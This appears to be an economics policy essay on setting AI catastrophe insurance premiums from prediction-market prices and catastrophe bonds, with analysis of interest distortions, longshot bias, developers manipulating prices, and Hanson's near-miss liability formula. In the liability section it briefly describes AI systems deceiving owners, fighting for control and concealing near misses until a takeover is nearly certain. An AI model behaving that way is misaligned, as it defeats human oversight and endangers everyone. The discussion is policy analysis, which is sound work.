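A contract is only worth buying if winners can collect and spend their money. Exchanges, banks and courts would still exist after a $50 billion cyberattack, so collecting would be a minor problem in the worked case. After human extinction nobody could collect, so a contract on extinction is worth nothing to a buyer whether the probability is 0.01% or 50%. Many catastrophes would fall between these extremes. If the true probability of a catastrophe is 1% but buyers expect to be able to use their winnings in only a tenth of cases, they will pay no more than 0.1 cents for a contract that pays $1.

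Interest causes the opposite error, a price that is too high. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, but enthusiastic buyers have pushed the price to 3%. To correct it, a trader has to pay $0.97 for a contract that pays $1 in a year if there is no catastrophe, a return of 3.1%. If stakes earn no interest and safe assets pay 4%, the trader earns more from the safe assets. Even a trader who is certain that no catastrophe will happen gains by correcting the price only when it is above 1 − 1/1.04, or about 3.8%. A price of 3.8% would give a premium of $1.9 billion, 38 times the premium at the true probability.

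The same problem affects a trader who wants to move the market maker's price from 1% back to 0.1%. They would have to put up about $230,000 for a year to earn $905, when a safe asset would pay about $9,200. Prices that are too low are easier to correct, because buying a contract for a twentieth of a cent ties up almost no money. Longer contracts make the problem worse. The threshold rises from 3.8% to 32% for a ten-year contract.

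### How accurate the markets have been

Prediction markets have done well on ordinary economic questions. Diercks and colleagues compared Kalshi's forecasts since 2022 with those of professionals. On the day before each Federal Reserve meeting on interest rates, the outcome traders considered most likely was always correct. Five months ahead, Kalshi's errors were about as large as the professionals'. On the day of each inflation release, the median forecast from Kalshi's prices missed headline inflation by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. For core inflation and unemployment, neither source was significantly better.

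These questions resolve within months and usually have several plausible answers. Diercks and colleagues warn that contracts on the least likely outcomes often trade so rarely that their prices are out of date. During 2025, Kalshi's traders also thought severe outcomes for the year, such as inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy, were much more likely than surveyed forecasters did, if their prices are read as probabilities. A risk premium or a difference of opinion could explain the gap.

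Gamblers have long tended to overpay for unlikely outcomes, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large exchange. Purchases at under 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a gain. The loss was 6% when every contract had equal weight, but the purchases gained 4% when every event had equal weight, so that an election with ten candidates counted once. Weighted by money spent, these purchases lost 46% in politics and 72% in finance but gained 25% in weather.

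An agency couldn't correct prices for favorite-longshot bias with a standard discount. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists several possible causes of the bias and warns against assuming any one of them without evidence from the specific market. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) reports that the bias is reversed in some baseball and hockey betting, and *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that it can change as settlement approaches.

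Pricing errors too small to matter much to gamblers would greatly distort a premium. On Polymarket, contracts bought for under 10 cents paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied. In the worked case, an error of that size would add $115 million to a $50 million premium. A 0.1% probability corresponds to a price of 0.1 cents, a hundredth of that 10-cent cutoff, so even these results are weak evidence about contracts that cheap.

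There is even less evidence on long-dated contracts. Polymarket purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83%, an amount that a safe asset paying 4% a year earns in about two and a half months. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe do not adjust returns for how long buyers waited, and they leave out contracts that were still open in March 2026, which would include many of the longest.

US law does not ban catastrophe contracts as a class. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the CFTC prohibit an event contract that involves terrorism, war, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if it finds the contract contrary to the public interest. A contract on an AI-assisted attack would probably fall into one of those categories, while a contract on an AI accident might not. Regulated contracts on inflation and interest rates exist, but they don't settle how the CFTC would treat contracts on AI attacks or accidents.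 An indemnity programme that relied on such a market would therefore need a ruling or a new statute first.

### Paying interest, or paying in advance

An exchange could remove most of the interest problem by investing traders' stakes in safe assets and passing on the income. But traders would lose their whole stake in a catastrophe, so they would probably want more than the safe rate plus whatever they earn from correcting the price. If they want an extra half a percentage point a year, the price can stay at 0.6% when the true probability is 0.1%, and the premium will be $300 million. Limits on position size also reduce the reward for correcting the price. Diercks and colleagues put Kalshi's maximum exposure in one market at $7 million. A trader who staked all of that to correct a price of 1% would expect to make about $64,000, while the correction would change the premium by $450 million.

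Bets on the end of the world pay the pessimist first, because a pessimist who wins won't be alive to collect. Caplan (2017), an economist who considers the danger fanciful, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500.

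The arrangement works only if the pessimist still has the money in 2030. Requiring a deposit would guarantee that, but the pessimist could then not spend the money before the world ends, which is the only reason to take the bet. A more basic problem is that a prepaid bet is a loan. Yudkowsky's debt doubles in about 13 years, which is 5.5% a year above inflation, and someone who expects the world to end could borrow from a bank instead. Colburn's terms are stronger evidence of belief, because doubling in under four years means paying at least 19% a year above inflation. But people also make public bets to draw attention to a cause, and $250 is a small sum.

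A market in such loans would be no better at estimating small probabilities. If the world has a 0.1% chance of ending each year, lenders need about 0.1 percentage points more interest. They would charge a slightly less reliable borrower that much more anyway, so nobody could tell which risk the extra interest reflected.

Supporters of "apocalypse insurance" want developers to make a similar payment in advance to everyone whose life they endanger. Critics object that such a payment isn't insurance, that there is no agreed probability to base it on, and that people would demand very different amounts to accept the same risk of death. If everyone had to consent, one rich person could refuse any offer. Some supporters would take the probability from a large prediction market, but its traders would face the same trouble collecting their winnings.

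### Paying against later forecasts

Traders can also bet on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and presumably know more, as *Bets on an Extreme Future* suggests. The paper also mentions Hanson's idea of a market in tickets to a survival shelter. The tickets would become more expensive as people grew more afraid, but they would be useful only for catastrophes that a shelter could protect people from.

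Srinivasan and colleagues developed the idea of paying against later forecasts into a self-resolving market, which never needs to know whether the event happened. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then replaces the true outcome in the payment formula. If the last forecaster gives the event a probability *r*, someone who changed the forecast from *p* to *q* receives an amount proportional to

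r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose the agency multiplies this by $1 million. A forecaster who moves the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5% earns about $4,100 if the last forecast is 0.5% and loses about $2,400 if it is 0.1%. The final few forecasters receive a flat fee because their forecasts could influence the last forecast too much.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that each forecaster has independent information and that all start from a common prior, so they would agree if they shared everything they knew. There must also be many later forecasters. If each one has a clue that is right 65% of the time, then by their formula it takes 172 of them to guarantee that a forecaster expects the last answer to be within 0.01 percentage points of their own. In the worked case, 0.01 percentage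 points is worth $5 million.

A large panel could supply that many people, but a common prior is harder to achieve, as the persistent disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters in the persuasion tournament suggests. Brown and McCormick conclude that self-resolving markets do not reliably reward truthful reporting without a common prior. A forecaster who thought the risk was 1% but expected a sceptic to make the final forecast would do better by reporting a lower figure.

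*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares self-resolving markets to bubbles, because nothing outside the market gives the contracts any value. It also describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. The prices were right 75% of the time, but the traders thought they were in an ordinary market, so the result is not evidence that a self-resolving market would work. Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their self-resolving market when they published its design, and they warn that very small probabilities may be hard to obtain with it.

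### Smaller losses and near misses

Markets could instead trade contracts on AI losses small enough to happen fairly often and leave winners able to collect. The agency would then have to assume a fixed relationship between small losses and large ones. Suppose traders put the annual chance of an AI loss above $1 billion at 5%, and the chance of exceeding a given loss falls as a power of its size, as it does for many kinds of disaster. The premium then depends heavily on the exponent:

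| Exponent | Chance of a loss above $50 billion | Premium in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71% | $354 million |
| 1 | 0.10% | $50 million |
| 1.5 | 0.014% | $7 million |

Traders can't settle which exponent is right, because that would take a record of large losses. Developers could also weaken the relationship between small and large accidents by working hard to prevent the common small ones and neglecting the rare large ones, which would lower the price without lowering the risk of catastrophe.

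Contracts on the early steps of the event tree avoid some of these problems. For example, an exchange could offer a contract on whether government testers will defeat a model's safeguards in more than 3% of attempts next quarter. It would resolve quickly, and its price would usually be far from zero, so interest and rounding wouldn't distort the price much. Experts would still have to estimate the probabilities of the later steps.

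Like Weil, Hanson would have courts add punitive damages for lesser harms, and his *Foom Liability* gives a formula for them. "Foom" is his term for an AI system that improves itself so fast that it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He expects many near misses, which are similar but less extreme failures, for each disaster of this kind. Developers would be liable even if they had been careful, and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

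D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are constants that policymakers choose. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. They are self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, intentional deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, large changes in the system's values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. If M is $1 million, H is $10 million, F is 3 and four conditions apply, the developer owes $891 million.

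Insurers would then set the premiums, with their own money at stake. A LessWrong post also titled *Foom Liability* supports the plan and suggests requiring cover of $10 billion to $100 billion. It roughly estimates that this would provide a tenth of the ideal incentive, since some accidents would cost more than any company could pay. Even the bottom of that range is 200 times the largest limit that specialist AI insurers now offer.

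The plan depends on near misses happening and being detected. Critics object that an AI system capable of taking over would wait until it was nearly certain to succeed, so the first visible failure could be the last. Developers would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Hanson replies that heavy penalties for detected near misses would push firms to prevent undetected ones too, and that an employee might leak the evidence. His plan would not cover an attempted takeover that the developer stopped before anyone was hurt, because he counts only events that harm someone.

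Policymakers would also have to choose F. In the example, an F of 2 would reduce the damages to $176 million, and an F of 4 would raise them to $2.8 billion. The right value depends on how much more likely a catastrophe becomes with each added condition, and insurers would have no more data on that than an expert panel.

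## Manipulation of a market price that sets a premium

If a government based the premium on a catastrophe probability taken from a prediction market, a developer could lower its premium by trading in that market. In the worked case, pushing the price of a catastrophe contract from 0.1 cents to 0.05 cents would halve the estimated probability and save the developer $25 million a year.

Traders can abuse such a market in other ways. They can change the outcome, as when a government tester bets that a model's safeguards will hold and then tests them less rigorously. If a contract pays only when official losses exceed $50 billion, someone betting against it could lobby for a low official estimate. An employee who knows about an unreported incident could also buy contracts before the news gets out. Trading on inside information usually makes the price more accurate, so it harms the premium less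 than it harms other traders, but it gives the employee a reason to keep quiet about the incident until the purchase is complete.

### The cost of halving the price

Suppose the contract trades on the logarithmic market maker, with liquidity parameter *b*. To lower the price from *p* to *q*, the developer buys contracts that pay if there is no catastrophe. If there is none, it gains b ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). If there is one, it loses b ln(p/q). A developer that privately believes the original price was right therefore expects to lose

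b [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The expression in brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If *b* is $10 million and the developer halves the price from 0.1% to 0.05%, the results are:

| | Chance | Result of the trade |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 99.9% | Gain of $5,000 |
| Catastrophe | 0.1% | Loss of $6.93 million |
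| Average | | Loss of $1,900 |

The developer saves $25 million for an expected loss of $1,900. It faces the large loss only if a catastrophe occurs, when it may be insolvent and its creditors would bear the loss.

A market maker that gives no credit would require the $6.93 million in advance. If deposits earn no interest and safe assets pay 4%, tying up that money for a year costs about $277,000. This is far more than the expected trading loss but only about a ninetieth of the saving.

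Most real markets are much easier to move. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) estimates how much one-sided trading has accompanied a five-point change in price. The median was $21,773 overall and $8,144 in technology markets. These figures cover only the 43% of contracts where trading had a detectable effect on the price. For a contract priced near 50%, the overall median corresponds to a *b* of about $200,000. With that *b*, halving the price in the worked case would require a deposit of about $140,000 and carry an expected loss of about $40.

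A competitor could also push up the price that sets a rival's premium. With *b* at $10 million, it would spend $90,500 to raise the price from 0.1% to 1% and expect to lose about $67,000 of that. The rival's premium would rise by $450 million.

These figures assume that nobody trades against the developer. Suppose instead that other traders know 0.1% is right and restore the price within a day of each push, and that the agency bases the premium on the year's average price. The developer then has to push every day. Its expected trading losses are about $700,000 a year, far less than it saves, but its deposits build up to $2.5 billion. If the deposits earn no interest, that costs the developer about $50 million, twice what it saves. Traders who keep restoring the price can therefore make manipulation unprofitable on an exchange that pays no interest, but prices that are too high are hard to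 correct on such an exchange, as the last section showed.

It is also unclear who would trade against the developer. Each correction costs about $5,000 and has an expected profit of $1,900, the amount the developer expects to lose. In 999 years out of 1,000, the traders correcting the price would lose the whole $1.8 million they spent, and few investment funds would accept such losses for long.

### Experiments on manipulated markets

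The best-known argument that manipulation does little harm is that it gives other people a financial reason to do research. *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models traders who know roughly what a manipulator wants and discount for it, so the average push has no effect on the price. Uncertainty about the manipulator's exact target can make prices more accurate, because it raises the profits of informed traders. Hanson's blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* compares manipulators to noise traders, whose trades have nothing to do with what an asset is worth.

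This argument fits developers poorly because they also have the best information. A developer might sell catastrophe contracts because its new safeguards work or because it wants a lower premium, and other traders can't tell which. If they assume the safeguards work, they will leave the price where the developer put it, but if they assume manipulation, they will ignore real good news.

Early laboratory experiments supported the optimists. Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave traders partial information about an asset, so that together they knew its true value, and paid some of them extra if the median price was high. The other traders allowed for the bias, and the manipulators failed. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, point out that manipulators in such experiments still bore their own trading losses. They ran a tougher test, in which the manipulators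 knew the true value, had plenty of cash and earned money only when outside forecasters bet on the wrong outcome. These manipulators made the price uninformative and misled the forecasters, although unfilled offers to buy and sell remained informative. The experiment had only one session for each set of conditions, so it shows that such an attack can work but gives little evidence of how often it would. A developer that loses $1,900 to save $25 million has much the same incentives as those manipulators.

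The largest field experiment also found that manipulation can last. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) used 817 markets on Manifold, where users traded a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. They randomly raised each price by five percentage points, lowered it by five or left it alone. The average gap between the raised and lowered prices fell from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days, or 56% of the original gap. In markets that were still open, 59% remained.

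Prices recovered faster in markets with more traders. Within a week, they reversed 33% of the shock in markets with at least the median number of traders and 17% in the rest. They reversed 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question and 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, spending an average of $15.72 on each. Prices recovered somewhat faster there, but those the researchers had raised were still higher than those they had lowered on all six days recorded.

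The laboratory and field results differ partly because the traders had different knowledge. In the early laboratory markets, traders together had good evidence about the asset's value, and they knew or could guess which way a manipulator would push the price. On Manifold, nobody had an agreed answer, and a five-point change looked like a trade someone might have had a reason to make. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, traders who begin with the same belief strongly resist a push, but when traders adopt the market price as their own belief, the push never fades. An earlier experiment with large racetrack bets fits this pattern. The effect of the bets disappeared within about 20 minutes, and bettors who see similar races every week probably have a good idea of the right odds. However, the experimenter also cancelled the bets before the race.

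A market on AI catastrophe would be more like Manifold than a racetrack, because traders would have no agreed probability to return to. If 56% of a push from 0.1% to 0.05% lasted, the developer would save $14 million a year. This estimate is rough, because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that were expensive to move, including many priced near 0% or 100%.

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with 100 well-informed bettors and one large trader who always valued the contract 10 percentage points too high. The large trader needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully. But when the other bettors relied heavily on the market price to form their own views, the price took longer to recover and sometimes swung back and forth.

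The same paper approximates the lasting error in the price as the large trader's share of the money multiplied by the error in that trader's valuation. A developer that traded as if a catastrophe were impossible would therefore need half of the money in the market to halve a price of 0.1%. If everyone else had committed $1 million, that would take another $1 million. A competitor that traded as if a catastrophe were certain would need only about 0.05% of the money to raise the price to 0.15%, which would add $25 million to the developer's premium. So the 40% threshold offers little protection in a small market, and almost none against a trader trying to raise a very low price.

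### Moving the figure that decides who gets paid

The clearest evidence of manipulation for profit comes from bets on Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that some traders apparently bought one side of the contract and then traded Bitcoin itself in the last few seconds to make that side win. Net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about half in the final ten seconds before each settlement. When a side had at least a 90% chance of winning but an unusually large late burst of trading went against it, it lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows.

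Over two months, 821 accounts made $8.2 million in the windows with such bursts and roughly broke even in the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The researchers identified manipulators by their profits and could not observe their intentions, so some of the 821 may have been lucky. But Bitcoin's price tended to fall back shortly after settlement, which would be odd if the late trades reflected real news.

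The problem was much smaller in fifteen-minute contracts. Late trading increased by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price of Bitcoin. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute contracts on an average price, which from the middle of that month covered the final 60 seconds. After that, a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its former effect. A group of 921 accounts had made $7.4 million from the suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change, but made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. These accounts were picked for their past winnings, so they would probably have done worse anyway. The stronger evidence is that late pushes stopped changing who won. Against a side with at least a 90% chance, they succeeded 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% after it, about as often as in normal windows.

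A premium that depends on a market price has the same weakness as the Bitcoin contract. Each percentage point on the catastrophe contract is worth $500 million to the developer, which can move the price by trading. If the agency read the price at noon on 31 December, the developer could push it down at 11:59 and sell its contracts at 12:01. If nobody else had traded in between, the developer would get all its money back from the logarithmic market maker, apart from any trading fees. If someone had already restored the price, the developer would lose about $5,000.

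Changing the outcome would be harder, at least for a $50 billion catastrophe, but it could be easy when the contract covers one of the early steps in the event tree. Suppose a contract pays if testers defeat a model's safeguards in more than 6 of 200 attempts. A tester who had bet against that result could stop trying after the sixth success.

*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses a simple version of the problem. Two people can trade a contract and then cast votes, and the contract pays the average of the votes. If the second person is likely to trade, the first moves the price to a fixed level, such as 80%, that leaves both a profit. The second then pushes the price to 100%, and both vote for the contract to pay out in full. The final price predicts the outcome perfectly but reveals almost nothing about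 what either person believed. If the second person is likely to stay out of the market and vote honestly, the first has to predict that vote, and the price becomes informative again. Testers and the officials who estimate losses should therefore not be allowed to trade.

### When acting on a price changes its meaning

A price that nobody is trying to manipulate can still mislead an agency. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott described this problem in 2010 with the example of a regulator that rescues banks when their share prices fall. Traders who expect a rescue will pay more for the shares of a failing bank. A middling share price may then mean that the bank is fairly healthy, or that it is in trouble and traders expect the regulator to rescue it.

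An AI agency could cause the same confusion. Suppose a developer's risk is 1% a year, and the agency has promised to order repairs that would cut it to 0.1% whenever the market price is above 0.5 cents. If the price is 1 cent, the agency will order the repairs, so the contract is worth 0.1 cents. If the price is 0.1 cents, the agency will do nothing, so the contract is worth 1 cent. No price can equal the contract's value once the agency's response is taken into account.

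A premium that rises smoothly with the price avoids that contradiction. Suppose every $100 million of premium leads the developer to cut its risk by 0.1 percentage points from the original 1%. The price settles at 0.67% and the premium at $333 million, which is the correct expected loss once the developer has responded. But officials can no longer tell from the price how dangerous the developer would be without the premium. An official who saw 0.67% and concluded that the programme was charging too much for a fairly safe company could cut the premium and raise the risk again. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott's remedy is for the authority to have good information of its own, so that it can tell which situation it is in. An agency with inspectors could make better use of a market price than one that had only the price.

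Brown and McCormick cite a result by Othman and Sandholm that, in some markets used to help an agency choose between options, a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by getting the worse option chosen.

For example, suppose an agency will require whichever of two safeguards has the lower conditional price for a catastrophe. Safeguard A's price is 0.1%, which matches the true risk. Safeguard B's price is 1%, but the true risk is 0.2%, and only one trader knows this. If the trader corrects only B's price, the agency will still choose A and the exchange will cancel the trades on B, so the trader will earn nothing. If the trader also pushes A's price up to 0.3%, the agency will choose B and the exchange will cancel the trades on A instead. With *b* at $10 million, the trader then expects to make about $48,000 on B. The risk is twice what it would have been under A, which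 adds $50 million a year to the government's expected payout.

### How well the defences work

Averaging the price over time is easy, and an agency should do it, if only to stop a developer from pushing the price for two minutes. Averaging worked for Bitcoin because a huge outside market pulls the price back within seconds. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about $3 million on Binance, compared with roughly 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket. A catastrophe contract has no such outside market, so if nobody trades against the developer, it can push the price once and leave it there. A one-year average then costs no more to manipulate than a one-day average. In Rasooly and Rozzi's markets, a 60-day average would still have picked up roughly two-thirds of the original push.

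A government could subsidise the market maker to make the price harder to move. For a manipulator's expected trading loss to match the saving from halving a small probability, *b* has to be about 2.6 times the indemnity's payout, whatever the probability is. In the worked case that is $129 billion, and the market maker could lose nearly $900 billion if the catastrophe happened. A smaller subsidy could at least make it worthwhile for someone to correct the price. But *b* would have to be about $5 billion to offer an expected profit of $1 million for undoing one such halving. The government could then owe traders up to $36 billion in the same year that it owed $50 billion under the indemnity.

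Smart and colleagues suggest limiting how much each person can trade. Kalshi's $7 million limit is just high enough to allow the $6.93 million push in the worked case, so the limit would have to be much lower. If nobody could deposit more than $100,000, one account could lower the price by only about 1%, although that would still save the developer $500,000. Halving the price would take about 70 accounts.

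A limit on deposits does little to stop someone from pushing the price up, because the contracts are cheap. A competitor could still raise the price tenfold with $90,500. Limiting the number of contracts would be better. With a limit of one million per person, nobody could move the price by more than about a tenth in either direction, a change worth about $5 million to the developer. The exchange would also have to know who owns each account. Polymarket's public records show which accounts profited from the Bitcoin contracts, but not how many people were behind them.

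A ban on trading by developers would directly address the motive for manipulation. US law requires exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and a catastrophe contract would probably fail that test if the company whose premium depended on it could trade freely. The ban would also have to cover employees, major investors and competitors, since they all gain or lose when the premium changes.

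A ban deprives the market of its best-informed traders. This hardly matters for good news, because a developer whose safeguards have improved can show the evidence to the agency's inspectors. It matters more for bad news, because an employee who has seen a concealed incident might be the only person who could push the price up to where it should be. But for $1,000 that employee could buy a million contracts at the original price and stand to gain $999,000 from a catastrophe, which is a dangerous incentive to give someone with access to the model. Paying whistleblowers to report to the agency would obtain the same information without giving them a stake in a disaster.

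The agency can use a market price most safely as a check on a premium it has set by other means. Suppose the agency's own estimate is 0.1%, and it has promised to review its work whenever the average market price is more than three times that. If a developer pushes the price down to avoid a review, the agency is no worse off than if the market had never existed. If a competitor pushes it up, the agency wastes some time on a review but doesn't have to change the premium. The agency could also look at the unfilled offers, which stayed informative in Deck and colleagues' experiment even after manipulators corrupted the price.

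A developer would still gain from suppressing a justified warning. With *b* at $10 million, the developer would expect to lose less than $6,000 by pushing the price from 0.5% to 0.3%, while a review that raised the agency's estimate to 0.5% would cost the developer $200 million a year. The agency should therefore find out who has been selling when the price falls suddenly.

The agency should also announce the rule for reviews in advance, because officials may otherwise ignore the market. In an experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021, *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*) found that people playing managers made too little use of prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated the prices.

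## Catastrophe bonds as a source of prices for AI risk

Investors stake far more money on catastrophe bonds than on most prediction markets. Insurers have sold the bonds since the mid-1990s to pass the cost of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors, and specialist funds compete to buy them. Buyers also earn interest on their stakes, while some prediction exchanges pay none, which makes it hard to correct prices that are too high. If investors took on the risk of an AI catastrophe, an agency might be able to use the return they accepted to estimate how likely they thought it was.

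### From sponsor to payout

Beazley, a London insurer that sells cyber cover, sponsored a typical bond in December 2025. The trade news service Artemis gives its terms in *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025). The issuer, PoleStar Re, is a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the money and pay it out. Investors gave it $300 million as collateral. They receive a coupon made up of the interest on the collateral and an annual fee from Beazley, called the risk spread. If a large cyber event happens by the end of 2028, some or all of the collateral goes to Beazley. Otherwise, investors get their money back.

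Investors could choose between three classes, each covering a share of a different range of Beazley's losses from one event:

| Class | Amount | Losses covered | Annual chance of any payout | Expected loss | Spread | Spread ÷ expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.98% | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.81% | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
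| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.33% | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

If an attack cost Beazley $800 million, Class C investors would lose everything, Class B investors would lose half and Class A investors would lose nothing, so Beazley would receive $110 million. Beazley pays about $25 million a year for this protection, and the modelled expected payout is about $3.7 million a year. The last column shows the spread multiple, the market's usual measure of how much investors charge per unit of expected loss.

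### Triggers

A catastrophe bond's trigger is the condition for a payout, so it determines which event the bond's price refers to. In the second quarter of 2026, bonds with indemnity triggers raised 81% of the money, those with industry-loss triggers 15% and those with parametric triggers 3%, according to Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026).

PoleStar Re has an indemnity trigger, which depends on the sponsor's own losses. An AI version might pay when one developer's liabilities from a single event exceed $500 million. Its payouts would closely match what an indemnity programme covers, but courts could take years to settle the liabilities, and investors' money would stay locked up until then. The developer would also have less reason to contest claims once investors were paying them.

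A parametric trigger depends on a measurement rather than on anyone's losses. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance research body, lists a $13.75 million bond from Hannover Re in 2024 whose payout depends on how long regions of a major American cloud provider are out of service. An AI bond could use outages at a model provider in the same way. Such a bond would pay quickly, but it might pay nothing after criminals used AI to make a virus, since every server could still be working. A trigger based on an AI system's behaviour, such as gaining unauthorised access to computers, would work only if someone noticed the behaviour, and OpenAI may have missed the Medicare breach for weeks.

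A bond with an industry-loss trigger pays out when an outside firm's estimate of losses across all insurers passes a set amount. Swiss Re used this kind of trigger for a $50 million cyber bond in 2023. An AI version might pay when insured losses from AI exceed $10 billion in a year. Because the trigger would count losses regardless of who caused them, nobody would have to decide which developer was at fault, but the bond's price would not distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. Insurers' AI exclusions would also keep much of the damage out of the total.

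### Reading a probability from a spread

To estimate the expected loss from a spread, an agency would divide by a multiple. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* reports a 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds, calculated by the rating agency AM Best. Suppose a bond with the same trigger as the indemnity in the worked case, and the same all-or-nothing payout, has a spread of 12%:

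| Multiple | Taken from | Implied expected loss | Pure premium in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.29 | All catastrophe bonds, second quarter of 2026 | 5.2% | $2.6 billion |
| 2.97 | Property bonds, 2025 | 4.0% | $2.0 billion |
| 5.1 | PoleStar Re, Class C | 2.4% | $1.2 billion |
| 8.5 | PoleStar Re, Class A | 1.4% | $0.7 billion |

The same spread can therefore justify premiums that differ almost fourfold. A long history of similar bonds would help an agency choose a multiple, but nobody has sold an AI bond. Even for familiar risks, the multiple changes with the supply of investors' money. Artemis puts the average for new bonds at 4.82 in the second quarter of 2023, 3.14 in the same quarter of 2025 and 2.29 in the same quarter of 2026. These figures allow for differences in modelled risk, so most of the fall reflects investors accepting a smaller spread for the same expected loss.

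Multiples also tend to be higher for rarer events, as they are in the PoleStar Re bond. A straight line through Classes A and C gives a spread of about 4.7% at zero expected loss and rises by about 2.8 percentage points for each point of expected loss. If AI bonds followed that line, an annual probability of 0.01% would give a spread of 4.7%, 0.1% would give 5.0% and 1% would give 7.5%. A difference of about a quarter of a point in the spread would then separate a premium of $5 million from one of $50 million. That difference is smaller than the 0.6 points by which Class B sits above the line, and smaller than Beazley's initial price range for each class, which was one point wide.

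Three classes of one bond are weak evidence for the exact line, but little better evidence exists for such rare events. The lowest expected loss on any bond in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.13%, which is above the middle estimate in the worked case. Bond prices might distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, but probably not a 0.1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

### Cyber bonds, the nearest precedent

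Cyber bonds show how much the price of an unfamiliar risk can change while the modelled risk stays about the same. Beazley's first bond sold under Rule 144A, which lets large institutions trade unregistered securities, had an expected loss of 1.26% and a spread of 13%, according to Artemis. Two years later, Class B of the new bond had an expected loss of 1.31% and a spread of 9%. An official who used the first bond's ratio of spread to expected loss to estimate risk from the second bond's spread would have concluded that the risk had fallen by about 30%, although the modelled risk had risen slightly.

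AM Best found multiples of 10.5 to 11.3 on two classes that Beazley issued in 2024, compared with 5.1 to 8.5 on its latest three. The multiple for Chubb, another insurer, also fell, from 6.7 to 5.4, even though its new bond covers the total of a year's losses, which normally costs more. AM Best thinks the novelty premium, the extra return investors want for an unfamiliar risk, may have shrunk but has not clearly disappeared. It also suggests that the multiples may have fallen because Beazley and Chubb had taught investors about their portfolios and models, in which case a new sponsor might not get such good terms.

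Gallagher Securities thinks the premium has disappeared, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond "innovation premium" largely eroded*. Gallagher arranged Beazley's bond and would profit from more such deals. The same article puts the average multiple in the last quarter of 2025 at 6.49 for cyber bonds and 2.44 for the whole market. These figures fit AM Best's view better. Part of the gap exists because cyber bonds have lower expected losses than many property bonds, but Artemis says they still cost more than property bonds with similar expected losses.

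The first AI bonds would probably carry a novelty premium too. If their multiples then fell as Beazley's did, from an average of 10.7 to 6.8, spreads would drop by 36% even if AI became no safer. An agency that still divided spreads by the old multiple to estimate expected losses would then cut developers' premiums by 36%.

The market can also go months without a new bond to price. *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Artemis, 2026) reported that, by September 2026, no sponsor had sold a 144A cyber bond that year. Brittany Baker of the modelling firm CyberCube explained that ordinary reinsurance had become cheap and that investors wanted more cyber bonds than sponsors were offering. The lull ended in November, when Beazley began marketing a bond of at least $200 million (Evans, 2026, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*). Investors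 can trade older bonds during such a gap, but those prices would reflect the old terms, and a developer might release several models in eleven months.

### Two designs for AI bonds

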